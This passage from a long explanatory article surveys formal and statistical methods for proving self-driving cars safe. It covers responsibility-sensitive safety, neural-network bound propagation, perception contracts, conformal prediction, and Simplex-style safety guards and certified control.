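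Habryka suspected that RSS would let a car drive recklessly near pedestrians if it made wrong assumptions about them. Manheim pointed out that under RSS, pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, and a car must be able to stay at least 50 cm away from someone standing in the road. The 50 cm is the distance a standing person covers by accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowing at the same rate. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of about 15 m, but the same calculation gives about 5 m.

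These rules resolve Habryka's objection only for pedestrians the car can see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly cross its path, so a car that hits a child stepping out from behind a van might not be responsible under the rules.

How cautiously the car must drive depends on how fast the rules assume hidden people can move. Suppose a child steps out 1 m to the side of the car's path, and the car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². A child walking at 1 m/s reaches the path after one second. At 8 m/s or less, the front of the car can always either stop short of the child or get past within that second. If the rules let the car assume that hidden children move at no more than 0.5 m/s, the limit rises to 24 m/s (54 mph). If the car has to allow for 2 m/s, no speed is slow enough. The theorem holds in all three cases, but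 whether the car protects children depends on the assumed speed somebody chooses.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can define who caused a crash. If a car slides on oil that a saboteur poured on the road, the saboteur is to blame, but the oil might have come from a lorry that tipped over by accident. If the car slides on ice, perhaps the city should have salted the road earlier. The commenter also asked whether a car should recognise a dangerous junction even after someone has removed the stop sign. Manheim had already argued in the post that people do not blame a human driver when someone maliciously removes a stop sign, and that existing law can punish the person who did it.

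RSS avoids these long chains of causes by assigning responsibility only to whoever broke a driving rule. This makes the definition precise enough for a proof, but it can give strange results. Taken literally, it makes the car responsible even when a saboteur poured the oil, because the car did not brake as hard as the rule requires. It also assigns no responsibility to the city. A court might reasonably disagree on both points. "Never causes a crash" therefore means "never breaks these rules before a crash", and the value of this guarantee depends on the rules.

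The same commenter noticed that Mobileye had a commercial interest in the definition. A company document promoted RSS partly as protection for carmakers against "unreasonable and unwarranted liability assignment". Hasuo, who has no such stake, also considers clearer liability a major benefit, since uncertainty about it discourages companies from deploying automated cars. Mobileye's interest is a good reason for carmakers not to choose the values themselves, though it does not affect the mathematics.

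The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected more broadly that a car will meet things its designers never thought of, such as new kinds of scooter, and that nobody can guarantee its perception system will recognise them as unfamiliar. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with the general claim but said it did not affect the narrower goal of cars that do not cause accidents.

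That reply is incomplete because a car that fails to notice a scooter will not make the proper response to it, and so can cause a crash even by RSS's definition. Manheim's plan treats such failures as a sensor error rate, but engineers can estimate that rate only for conditions they have sampled, and Dietterich's point was about unsampled conditions.

Dietterich also suggested a better name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added "modulo assumptions" to his title. By this measure, RSS has made some progress. It replaces the vague assumption that other drivers will behave reasonably with a short list of numbers that engineers can compare with real traffic. But it hasn't shrunk the assumption that the car sees everything relevant.

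### Use in products and standards

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* reported in 2019 that Mobileye and its then parent company, Intel, were using RSS in their test fleet of automated vehicles. Strauss and Mitsch wrote in 2023 that RSS was the basis of Mobileye's self-driving car. Other developers can use some of the rules through a published software library. Hasuo notes that the library works with simulators such as Baidu's Apollo.

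Researchers still use RSS widely, often as a standard for comparison. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations for self-driving software, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It replaces them with a version closer to the physical limits to find situations that a car could survive but the software under test does not. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the rules to cars that send some of their computing to outside machines.

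RSS has influenced the form of the assumptions in standards more than their values. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes thresholds from RSS as one possible choice for the safety-distance measures in J3237, a document on measuring the safety of automated driving. Supporters of RSS also helped develop IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 that lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard does not set the numbers, so two carmakers could both follow it and require very different gaps at 30 m/s.

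## Experiments on learned perception and steering

RSS, like the train and cruise-control proofs, takes the positions and speeds of nearby objects as given. In a real car, a learned component, usually a neural network, estimates them from camera images. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Proving that such a network's perception is correct first requires a definition of correct perception.

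Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" formally in terms of an image's pixels. A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels consists of 921,600 brightness values, and the definition would be a formula that is true of exactly those combinations of values that show a pedestrian. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a van, but exclude a poster of a person on a bus shelter. Engineers use neural networks to detect pedestrians because they cannot write this formula. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, makes the general point that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties typically have no analytical form.

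Researchers therefore prove narrower statements. A common one is local robustness, which means that if a network detects a pedestrian in a given photograph, it still detects one when every pixel changes by up to some small amount. This does not show that the network's output for the original photograph is correct. If the network missed a pedestrian, a robustness proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered version.

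Small changes to pixels also describe bad weather poorly. As Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a set of changes large enough to include turning day into night also allows images no camera could produce.

Another approach is to have a second neural network generate the images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test problem in which one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, with four other inputs that vary the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the image. This makes the specification simple, because the estimate should match the requested distance. But a proof covers only the images that the generating network can produce.

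### Calculating the range of a network's output

Once researchers have chosen a set of inputs, the usual method of verification is bound propagation. It uses the network's weights to compute a range that the output cannot leave for any input in the set. A network with two ReLU units shows how this works. The input s lies between 0 and 1, the units compute

h₁ = ReLU(2s − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2s),

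and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. At s = 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. At s = ½ both are 0, and at s = 1 their values are 1 and 0. The output never exceeds 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation keeps one range for each unit. Both 2s − 1 and 1 − 2s lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because it allows both units to reach their maximum together, which would require s to be 0 and 1 at once.

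The error grows with depth. If y becomes the input to another pair of units like the first, the true output still never exceeds 1, but the method starts from a range of 0 to 2 and ends with 0 to 4. A third pair gives 0 to 8, and after ten pairs the upper bound is 1,024. If the safe limit were 1.5, the method could not confirm that the network was safe, even though it would be.

Cutting the input range into pieces helps, as it did with the stop-sign car's speed. When s is between 0 and ½, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1. In the other half, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so the bound for one pair of units falls to 1.

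A family of methods called CROWN instead bounds each unit's output with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ s and h₂ ≤ 1 − s, and adding the two gives y ≤ 1. This bound is tighter than the one from separate ranges because the lines preserve both units' dependence on s.

Straight lines are still an approximation. At s = ½ both units output 0, but the lines allow each to be as high as ½. This slack carries into the next layer, which adds its own. Ghalan and colleagues found that making a network deeper, with the same number of units, widened its bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7. The best tools combine straight lines with cutting, although the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as expected from the NP-completeness result.

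### How large a network the tools can handle

Early work on network verification used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers replaced a large table of advice, like the ACAS X table, with 45 small neural networks of 300 ReLU units each. Requirements were easier to write for these networks than for a camera network because each has only five inputs, all physical quantities describing the two aircraft, so a requirement can refer directly to an intruder's distance. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes per check.

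The competition's regular track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, so verification tools may now improve quickly.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. That figure makes the state of the art look better than it is, because difficulty also depends on how much the input may vary, and some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change. The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used design, and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of network, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly. In a problem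 about camera movement, the camera may shift by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Special training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small images into ten classes, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The networks classified about 57% of the unchanged images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the classification stayed correct under all allowed changes for about 35% of the images.

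Users must also take a verifier's answer partly on trust. One tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN gave only one. Many tools treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, which can put an output very close to a limit on either side of it. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check, as theorem provers already do.

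### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University published an experiment applying bound propagation to end-to-end steering. They describe such verification against realistic driving conditions as largely unexplored.

The experiments used two roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One is a highway loop and the other is an urban arterial road with tighter bends. Each road has two networks, one trained only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The two highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units, and the two arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. Each network takes a small image from a single front camera and outputs a steering angle. A simple controller keeps the car at 20 mph, and there is no traffic.

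The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m (2.19 ft) on each side when the car is centred. A drive fails if the car drifts further than that.

To describe fog in a form that a verifier can use, the team rendered each scene twice from the same camera position, once clear and once foggy. They then defined a range of blends:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

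They did the same for night and low sun. The verifier then handles one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of pixels. The team first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but abandoned it because the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with random variation, which two fixed images cannot represent.

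The next step was to turn the lane limit into a steering limit. If a car's steering is off by a constant small angle Δ for T seconds, it moves sideways by

v²T²Δ/2L,

where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles, here about 3 m. With T = 1.85 s, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 s to match the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway, then kept the same value for the arterial road.

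They took images at intervals along each road and used CROWN to bound how far the fog, darkness or low sun could move the steering from its clear-image value at each position. The verifier certifies a network if the average of these errors over the whole lap cannot exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction, even if the strength s differs from place to place. The arterial road has 133 positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths would take 10¹³³ drives, while the calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

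The team also drove three laps with each network in each condition. The table compares the two kinds of result and omits clear conditions, where the steering error is zero by definition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Highway, trained in all four | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
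| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, trained in all four | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; certified |

The results agree in 10 of 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence because the team fitted the 1.85 s to that road, though they report that any value within a 1.7-fold range gives the same results. On the arterial road, four of the six results agree and the other two err on the side of caution. In one certified case, in low sun, the car drifted 2.19 ft, its full allowance.

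The results for fog and night are cautious because the average error can exceed the limit when the strength of the fog or darkness varies, though no single strength pushes it that far. The team found varying patterns that raise the error to about 1.2 times the limit. Real fog is patchy too, but its thick and thin patches would rarely fall in just the places that push the steering in the same direction.

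The paper's title refers to failures at strengths of fog and low sun in which nobody drove. For the arterial network trained in clear conditions, the average error was 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times in full-strength low sun, so a test of only those two conditions would have passed it. The largest errors occurred at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun.

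Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane on every lap. This is doubtful, because the car drove those laps at full strength and the team has not yet tested the intermediate ones. The car left its lane in conditions where its average error was well within the limit, so the average must not reflect everything that affects whether the car stays in its lane.

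One possible reason is that the average error over a lap can stay low despite a large error on one stretch of road. Suppose the steering is off by twice the limit at 10 successive positions, about 16 seconds of driving, and perfect at the other 123. The lap average is only 0.15 of the limit, so the verifier would certify the network. But by the team's formula, an error of that size takes the car out of its lane in 1.3 seconds unless the network corrects it. The team first tried a limit on the worst single image, but it rejected networks that drove well. A limit on the average error over every few seconds might be a better compromise.

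The blended images also don't quite match real weather. In the standard formula for fog, the light from an object fades exponentially with distance. Where full-strength fog lets through 82% of an object's light, an equal blend of the clear and foggy images looks like fog 48% as dense. For a more distant object, where only 14% gets through, the same blend looks like fog 28% as dense, so no uniform fog matches both. An equal blend of day and night is even less realistic, since it combines daylight with the glow of the car's headlights.

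The calculation therefore proves a limit on the average steering error over a set of blended simulator images. The claim that a car within this limit stays in its lane depends on a fitted constant and a small number of simulated drives. The result is still useful because it covers a continuous range of conditions, which no test programme could do, and it identified every network that failed on the road.

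### Perception contracts

Fulton and colleagues suggested that requirements for a vision system are easier to state if they start from the controller that will use its output. A controller can tolerate perception errors if they are small enough. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed this idea into the perception contract, a stated limit on perception error within which the controller is proved safe.

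Suppose the stop-sign car, which needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s, uses a camera network that estimates the distance to the sign with an error of at most 1 m. If the car starts to brake by the time the estimate falls to 7.25 m, the true distance is still at least 6.25 m and the car stops in time. This is a proof, and it holds for any camera network that meets the 1 m limit. The engineers then test statistically whether the network meets that limit, by showing it thousands of images with known distances and counting how often the error is 1 m or less.

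Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define the idea more generally. A contract M gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. It must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the network's output is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe whichever outputs in M(x) the controller receives.

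If both are true, the vehicle is safe. The limit can vary with the state, so it might allow a larger error in an aircraft's position estimate far from the runway than close to it. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights, so it also works for networks far too large for bound propagation.

The group first applied contracts to lane keeping. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) studied a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, with a lane-detection network called LaneNet. It used several measures of lane following. One combines distance from the centre with heading, so that a car to one side scores zero if it is steering back at the appropriate angle. The researchers built the contract from data and used program analysis to check that the controller was correct under it. They could check whether LaneNet met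 the contract only by sampling.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues then studied a system that uses a camera to land an aircraft. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a standard geometric calculation works out the aircraft's position and direction from those points. The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. It must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

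Perception depends on the light, so the team varied the overall brightness and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample many positions and lighting conditions, and fit a contract to the network's errors.
2. Compute the aircraft's reachable set, assuming that perception stays within the contract.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, stop. The landing is safe under the contract.
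4. If part of it leaves the boxes, remove the lighting conditions with the worst errors, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeat.

If all of the reachable set leaves the boxes at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample instead.

For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a safe contract after 12 rounds. It had removed some surprising conditions, such as nearly normal brightness with the sun at certain angles, where glare hid the runway points from the network. At the same sun angles but much lower brightness, the sun made up for the dim light and the network worked well. In 10 simulated landings under conditions the algorithm had removed, the aircraft left the boxes 8 times. Finding such conditions in advance is probably the method's most practical use.

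Within the remaining conditions, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled outputs met the contract. To allow for chance, Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples. If a fraction p̂ of n samples conform, the true fraction is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/2n),

except with probability δ. With n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, the correction is 0.9 percentage points, so the true figure is at least about 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality requires a contract fixed before the sampling, whereas the team fitted theirs to the samples, so the margin is slightly less certain than this suggests.

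The safety proof needs every output to meet the contract, so 91.5% is not enough. The team also ran 30 simulated landings, each with about 1,000 outputs. Of these outputs, 98.6% met the contract, so about 14 per landing did not. If errors were independent, only about one landing in a million would have none. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of error-free landings would be higher, but the theorem clearly does not cover most of the simulated landings.

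Even so, the aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30, presumably because a brief error does little harm when the aircraft is otherwise on course. That is good evidence from testing, but 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

A second case study, of a drone flying through gates in a simulated laboratory, produced a similar result with a weaker contract. Only 72.4% of sampled outputs met the contract, yet the drone stayed on its permitted path in all 20 test flights. The drone failed in 19 of 20 flights under conditions that the algorithm had excluded.

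Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that the group had "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking and aircraft landing. Mitra described the work more accurately in the same article, saying his team can give "a statistical guarantee" of whether, and how far, a network meets the proved limits. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was then testing the approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year.

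### Correcting perception while driving

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle does not know. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore trained a model to work in reverse, taking a perception output and returning a set of states that contains the true one with high probability. A quadcopter whose controller used these sets landed safely on a pad, while one without them failed.

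In September 2026, Miao, Darir and Mitra applied the same idea to cars in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their system works out which true states could have produced the camera network's output, then gives the controller the riskiest of them. For example, if the network estimates a gap of 30 m to the car ahead but the true gap could be from 22 to 33 m, the controller uses 22 m.

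Miao and colleagues tested the correction in simulated cruise control on various roads and in various weather. Without it, the system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of these (73%) and made the journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the set of possible states did not always contain the true one.

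The paper proves that the set contains the true state if the network meets its contract. But the set could not be calculated exactly, so a second neural network was trained to estimate it, and the proof does not cover the second network's mistakes. The paper describes the result as a "semi-formal" guarantee.

Missed objects are harder to handle than wrong distances. In one of the bad-weather scenes that Miao and colleagues show, the network fails to detect the vehicle ahead. If a network can miss a car 10 m away, it could output "road clear" when such a car is present. A controller that always acted on the riskiest state consistent with the network's output would then brake on every empty road. To avoid this, engineers have to assume that the network never misses a nearby object, or never misses it for longer than some fraction of a second, and they must support that assumption with data.

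### Conformal prediction

Unlike a count of the outputs that meet a contract, conformal prediction can directly give the chance that a whole drive is safe. This statistical method, which has become popular in the field, uses past errors to calculate a limit that the next error will probably not exceed.

Suppose engineers make 99 test drives and record the largest perception error in each. They sort the 99 errors and use the 90th smallest, say 0.8 m, as the limit. If the next drive is of the same kind as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and therefore at least a 90% chance of being at most 0.8 m. In general, with N past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list.

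The method does not depend on how the network works or what pattern its errors follow, but it needs many drives if the permitted failure rate is low. With 99 drives, the highest confidence it can provide is 99%, reached by using the largest error seen. A failure rate of one in a million would require 999,999 drives.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines such limits with reachable sets. The main difficulty was that a single limit for all situations is too cautious. A camera image may blur at high speed, for instance, so a limit that covers fast driving is needlessly large for slow driving. An optimisation algorithm therefore divides the possible states into regions, each with its own limit. The software then computes where the vehicle could go if its perception errors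 stayed within those limits.

Geng and colleagues also had to set the confidence level for the drive as a whole, not for each step separately. A simple step-by-step method needs 99.95% confidence at every step to be 95% sure of all 100 steps in a drive, which takes at least 1,999 test drives and gives very loose limits.

The experiments used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both, the reachable sets were much smaller than those from an earlier method that varied the limit with time instead of state. Smaller sets make it easier to show that a vehicle avoids an obstacle.

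The calculation of the reachable sets is a proof if the equations of motion are accurate. The argument about rankings is also a proof, but its conclusion is a probability. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the test drives and the new drive were equally likely to come in any order. Testing a car in summer and then using it in winter breaks this assumption. If low winter sun raises typical errors from 0.8 to 3 m, the 90% figure no longer applies. Changing the controller can also break the assumption, because the car then gets into different situations.

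The guarantee is also an average over all drives. Suppose 4% of a car's drives are at night and its perception error exceeds the limit on every one of them. A 95% guarantee could still be correct, but it would not protect somebody who drives only at night.

Perception contracts have the same weakness. Li and colleagues state that their results make sense only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples. *Science of Safe AI* says such probabilistic methods are brittle when conditions change and may miss rare events. Dietterich's objection about unfamiliar scooters is the same point in non-statistical terms.

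### How far this is from a production car

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews current research and concludes that formal verification of complex end-to-end systems is "much less developed than empirical benchmarking". Most published safety improvements are better test scores or added features such as emergency braking. The survey leaves out commercial systems whose makers publish too little detail, so any comparison with cars on the road is indirect.

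The networks in Ghalan and colleagues' experiment resemble early end-to-end systems, which turned one camera image into one steering angle. Modern systems may combine several cameras with lidar, radar, maps and a route. They typically output a path for the next few seconds, or several possible paths, each with a probability. Some contain a world model, which predicts how the scene would develop if the car took each path. Others include a language model that reasons about the scene.

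Each of these features makes bound propagation harder. Many modern systems use transformers, which multiply values that depend on the input, and straight lines approximate a product less well than they approximate a ReLU unit. Some systems build a path in many small steps, each of which adds depth. A system that remembers earlier images needs a proof that covers whole sequences of them. The specification also gets harder, because whether a path is safe depends on what other people do, whereas Ghalan and colleagues' specification only required a car to stay in an empty lane.

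Verification tools have improved greatly since ACAS Xu, and with AI now helping to write them, they may soon be able to verify much larger networks. That would ease the computational limit, but researchers would still need a definition of a pedestrian and a realistic mathematical description of fog.

Perception contracts avoid the problem of size, but they need a point where perception ends and control begins, so that engineers can check an estimate, such as a distance, against the true value. A network that goes straight from images to a path gives no such estimate, and there is no single true path to compare with its output. Some end-to-end systems also output a map of occupied space or a list of objects, which engineers could test against a contract. But the part of the network that plans the path may also use other information from the images, so the car could choose a path through occupied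 space even if the map were always accurate.

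## Proving a guard around an unproven driver

Where neither bound propagation nor a perception contract works for a driving network, engineers can leave the network unproved and put a small program, called a safety guard, between it and the brakes, throttle and steering. A checker in the guard passes on each command from the network if the car would still be safe afterwards. Otherwise, a simple fallback controller in the guard takes over, usually by braking. Engineers then need a proof only for the guard, which covers both the checker and the fallback controller.

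Lui Sha and co-workers described this design, called Simplex, in the late 1990s. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, explains that the designers define a safe region, which excludes collisions and other unacceptable states. Inside it they define a smaller recovery region, the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The fallback takes over at the edge of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, runs alongside the complex main controller and keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

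For the stop-sign car, the safe region is x ≤ m and the recovery region is v² ≤ 2b(m − x). The in-lane controller that Selvaraj and colleagues proved is also a guard of this kind, since the proposed acceleration could come from any software.

### What the proof has to cover

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. It assumes that the checker accepts only safe commands, that the guard is operating in the conditions it was designed for, and that the car starts in a set of states from which the fallback always has a safe command that keeps the car in the set. Under these assumptions, the car carries out either a command that the checker accepted or one from the fallback, and both are safe however badly the network drives.

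The checker must test whether the car can still stop in time after carrying out a command. Suppose the stop-sign car is doing 10 m/s, 6.5 m from the sign, and needs 6.25 m to stop. If it holds its speed for a tenth of a second, it will be 5.5 m from the sign and unable to stop in time. A checker that looked for a collision only within that tenth of a second would accept the command. The assumptions in *Synergistic Simplex* require the fallback's commands to leave the car able to stop, but don't explicitly require this of the network's commands, so the definition of a safe command has to include it.

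The check must also finish in time. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, build the delay into a speed limit. If the guard is certain to detect an obstacle at distance D, takes at most L seconds to respond and brakes at a, the car can stop when vL + v²/2a ≤ D. The highest safe speed is therefore

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulation, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.7 m/s (40 mph), which corresponds to a D of about 21 m. If the guard took half a second to respond, the limit would fall to 14.4 m/s.

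### Fallbacks in layers

A fallback depends on its own assumptions, which can fail during the drive. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, by Eberhart, Dubut, Haydon and Hasuo, addresses this by adding a second fallback with a weaker guarantee that depends on weaker assumptions.

The example is again the car that must stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The first fallback gets it there if the other cars hold their speed. If one of them speeds up or brakes, the second fallback takes over, which no longer aims for the stopping place and only keeps the RSS distance from vehicles ahead. The proof covers both guarantees and assumes only that the main driver cannot jump across a lane.

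The first fallback must hand over control while the second can still keep the car safe. The guard therefore checks the second fallback's starting condition throughout the first one's manoeuvre. Before a lane change, it also checks the condition for the lane the car is about to enter. Control could also pass back and forth forever, so that the car never finishes the manoeuvre. To prevent this, Eberhart and colleagues limit the number of switches or set time limits on switching. They also return control only at a larger safety margin than the one at which the guard takes over.

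The design had no collisions in simulation with a prototype planner from Mazda as the main driver. In one run, another car braked for half a second just as the guarded car was accelerating to merge. The second fallback braked, then handed control back to the first, which completed the merge and reached the shoulder.

### Whether the guard can trust its inputs

Like the earlier proofs, these assume correct perception. If the perception network misses a stopped lorry, a guard that reads its output will miss the lorry too, so safety would again depend on an unproven component.

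A guard could have its own, simpler perception, but Chow and colleagues argue that this does not work in a car. They list three properties that a monitor (their word for the guard) needs:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough to prove correct.
- **Honest:** it intervenes only when the driver's command is actually dangerous.
- **Sound:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

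A monitor can be sound by never letting the car move, or honest by never intervening, but achieving both takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is not sound because it may brake too late to prevent a crash. Systems that apply RSS using the car's full perception can be both sound and honest, but they cannot be verified.

Chow and colleagues use snow to illustrate the problem. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a certain share of lidar points come from within the stopping distance. If snowflakes produce 12% of the points on a snowy day and a motorcycle produces 8% on a clear one, any threshold high enough to ignore the snow also ignores the motorcycle. A program that could tell snow from motorcycles would solve this, but it would be harder to verify.

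*Perception Simplex* suggests that simple perception can do more than Chow and colleagues allow. To avoid a collision, a guard needs to detect an obstacle and estimate its distance, but it doesn't need to identify the obstacle. Underestimating the distance only makes the car more cautious, so the proof needs a limit only on overestimates.

The guard in *Perception Simplex* uses an older lidar algorithm with no neural network. The algorithm compares successive lidar points, moving outwards from the car. On a flat road the points lie along the ground, so the algorithm reports an obstacle where the line between two of them tilts upwards by more than 10 degrees. The beams leave the sensor at known angles, so geometry determines how tall an obstacle must be at each distance to guarantee that the algorithm detects it.

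The researchers also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, in which 7,565 labelled objects posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. They concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. However, many of the 7,565 were the same objects in successive frames, so the test covered fewer distinct objects than that.

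The proof assumes clear air and surfaces that reflect the laser normally. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In the simulated set-up, haze would reduce the range to 10 m and the speed limit to about 12 m/s. Dense fog would reduce the range to 1 m, and the guarantee would not apply because the nearest road the roof-mounted lidar can see is farther away than that.

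The proof also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It ignores anything hidden behind a detected obstacle, which is reasonable for a parked car but not for a child about to step out from behind one. The method cannot detect whether a traffic light is red. The objection therefore fails for stationary obstacles in clear air, where the guard's own perception can be proved, but it still applies to much of city driving.

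### Making the driver supply evidence

Chow and colleagues propose a different remedy, which relies on checking an answer often being much easier than finding it. In their design, called certified control, the driver must send the monitor a certificate with each command. It contains the proposed action, the sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the driver can choose which readings to include but cannot invent them.

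Suppose the driver plans to continue straight ahead. Each lidar point shows that nothing blocked the line between the sensor and that point. The driver selects points beyond the stopping distance that together cover the lane, leaving out any reflections from snow. The monitor only has to check that the points span the lane without large gaps. If the driver mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out its points, there will be a gap where the branch is.

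The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. It rejected the certificate when the researchers made the driver wrongly discard points from plastic cables, which stood in for branches. The monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produces the certificate.

The permitted gap limits what the monitor can detect. In one setting, the monitor can rule out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance it would detect a car but not a motorcycle. With the same angular gap, it could miss something 30 cm wide beyond about 32 m. The certificate also shows only that the lane was empty when the lidar measured it, and someone may enter it a moment later.

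Lane markings are harder to certify because their meaning is a social convention. The driver sends the monitor a camera image and the lane lines it has inferred. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match marks in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors that openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, during which a car at 70 mph travels 5.6 m.

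The team looked at a video frame in which a Tesla had apparently mistaken a bright reflection along a concrete barrier for a lane line. The spacing check would have rejected it, but a reflection in a slightly different place might have passed, so they added lidar points to the certificate to show that each line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the lines. But the monitor gets the position of the ground from the driver's software, so that part of the software must still be right.

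Certified control thus answers the objection about perception for some facts that are easy to check once somebody has found the evidence. Chow and colleagues assume that designers can explain the driver's decisions, which they can't do for an end-to-end network. This may not matter much for obstacles, because a separate program could collect lidar points along the path the network proposes. But a network that never outputs lane lines cannot supply a lane certificate.

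### Rules around an end-to-end driver

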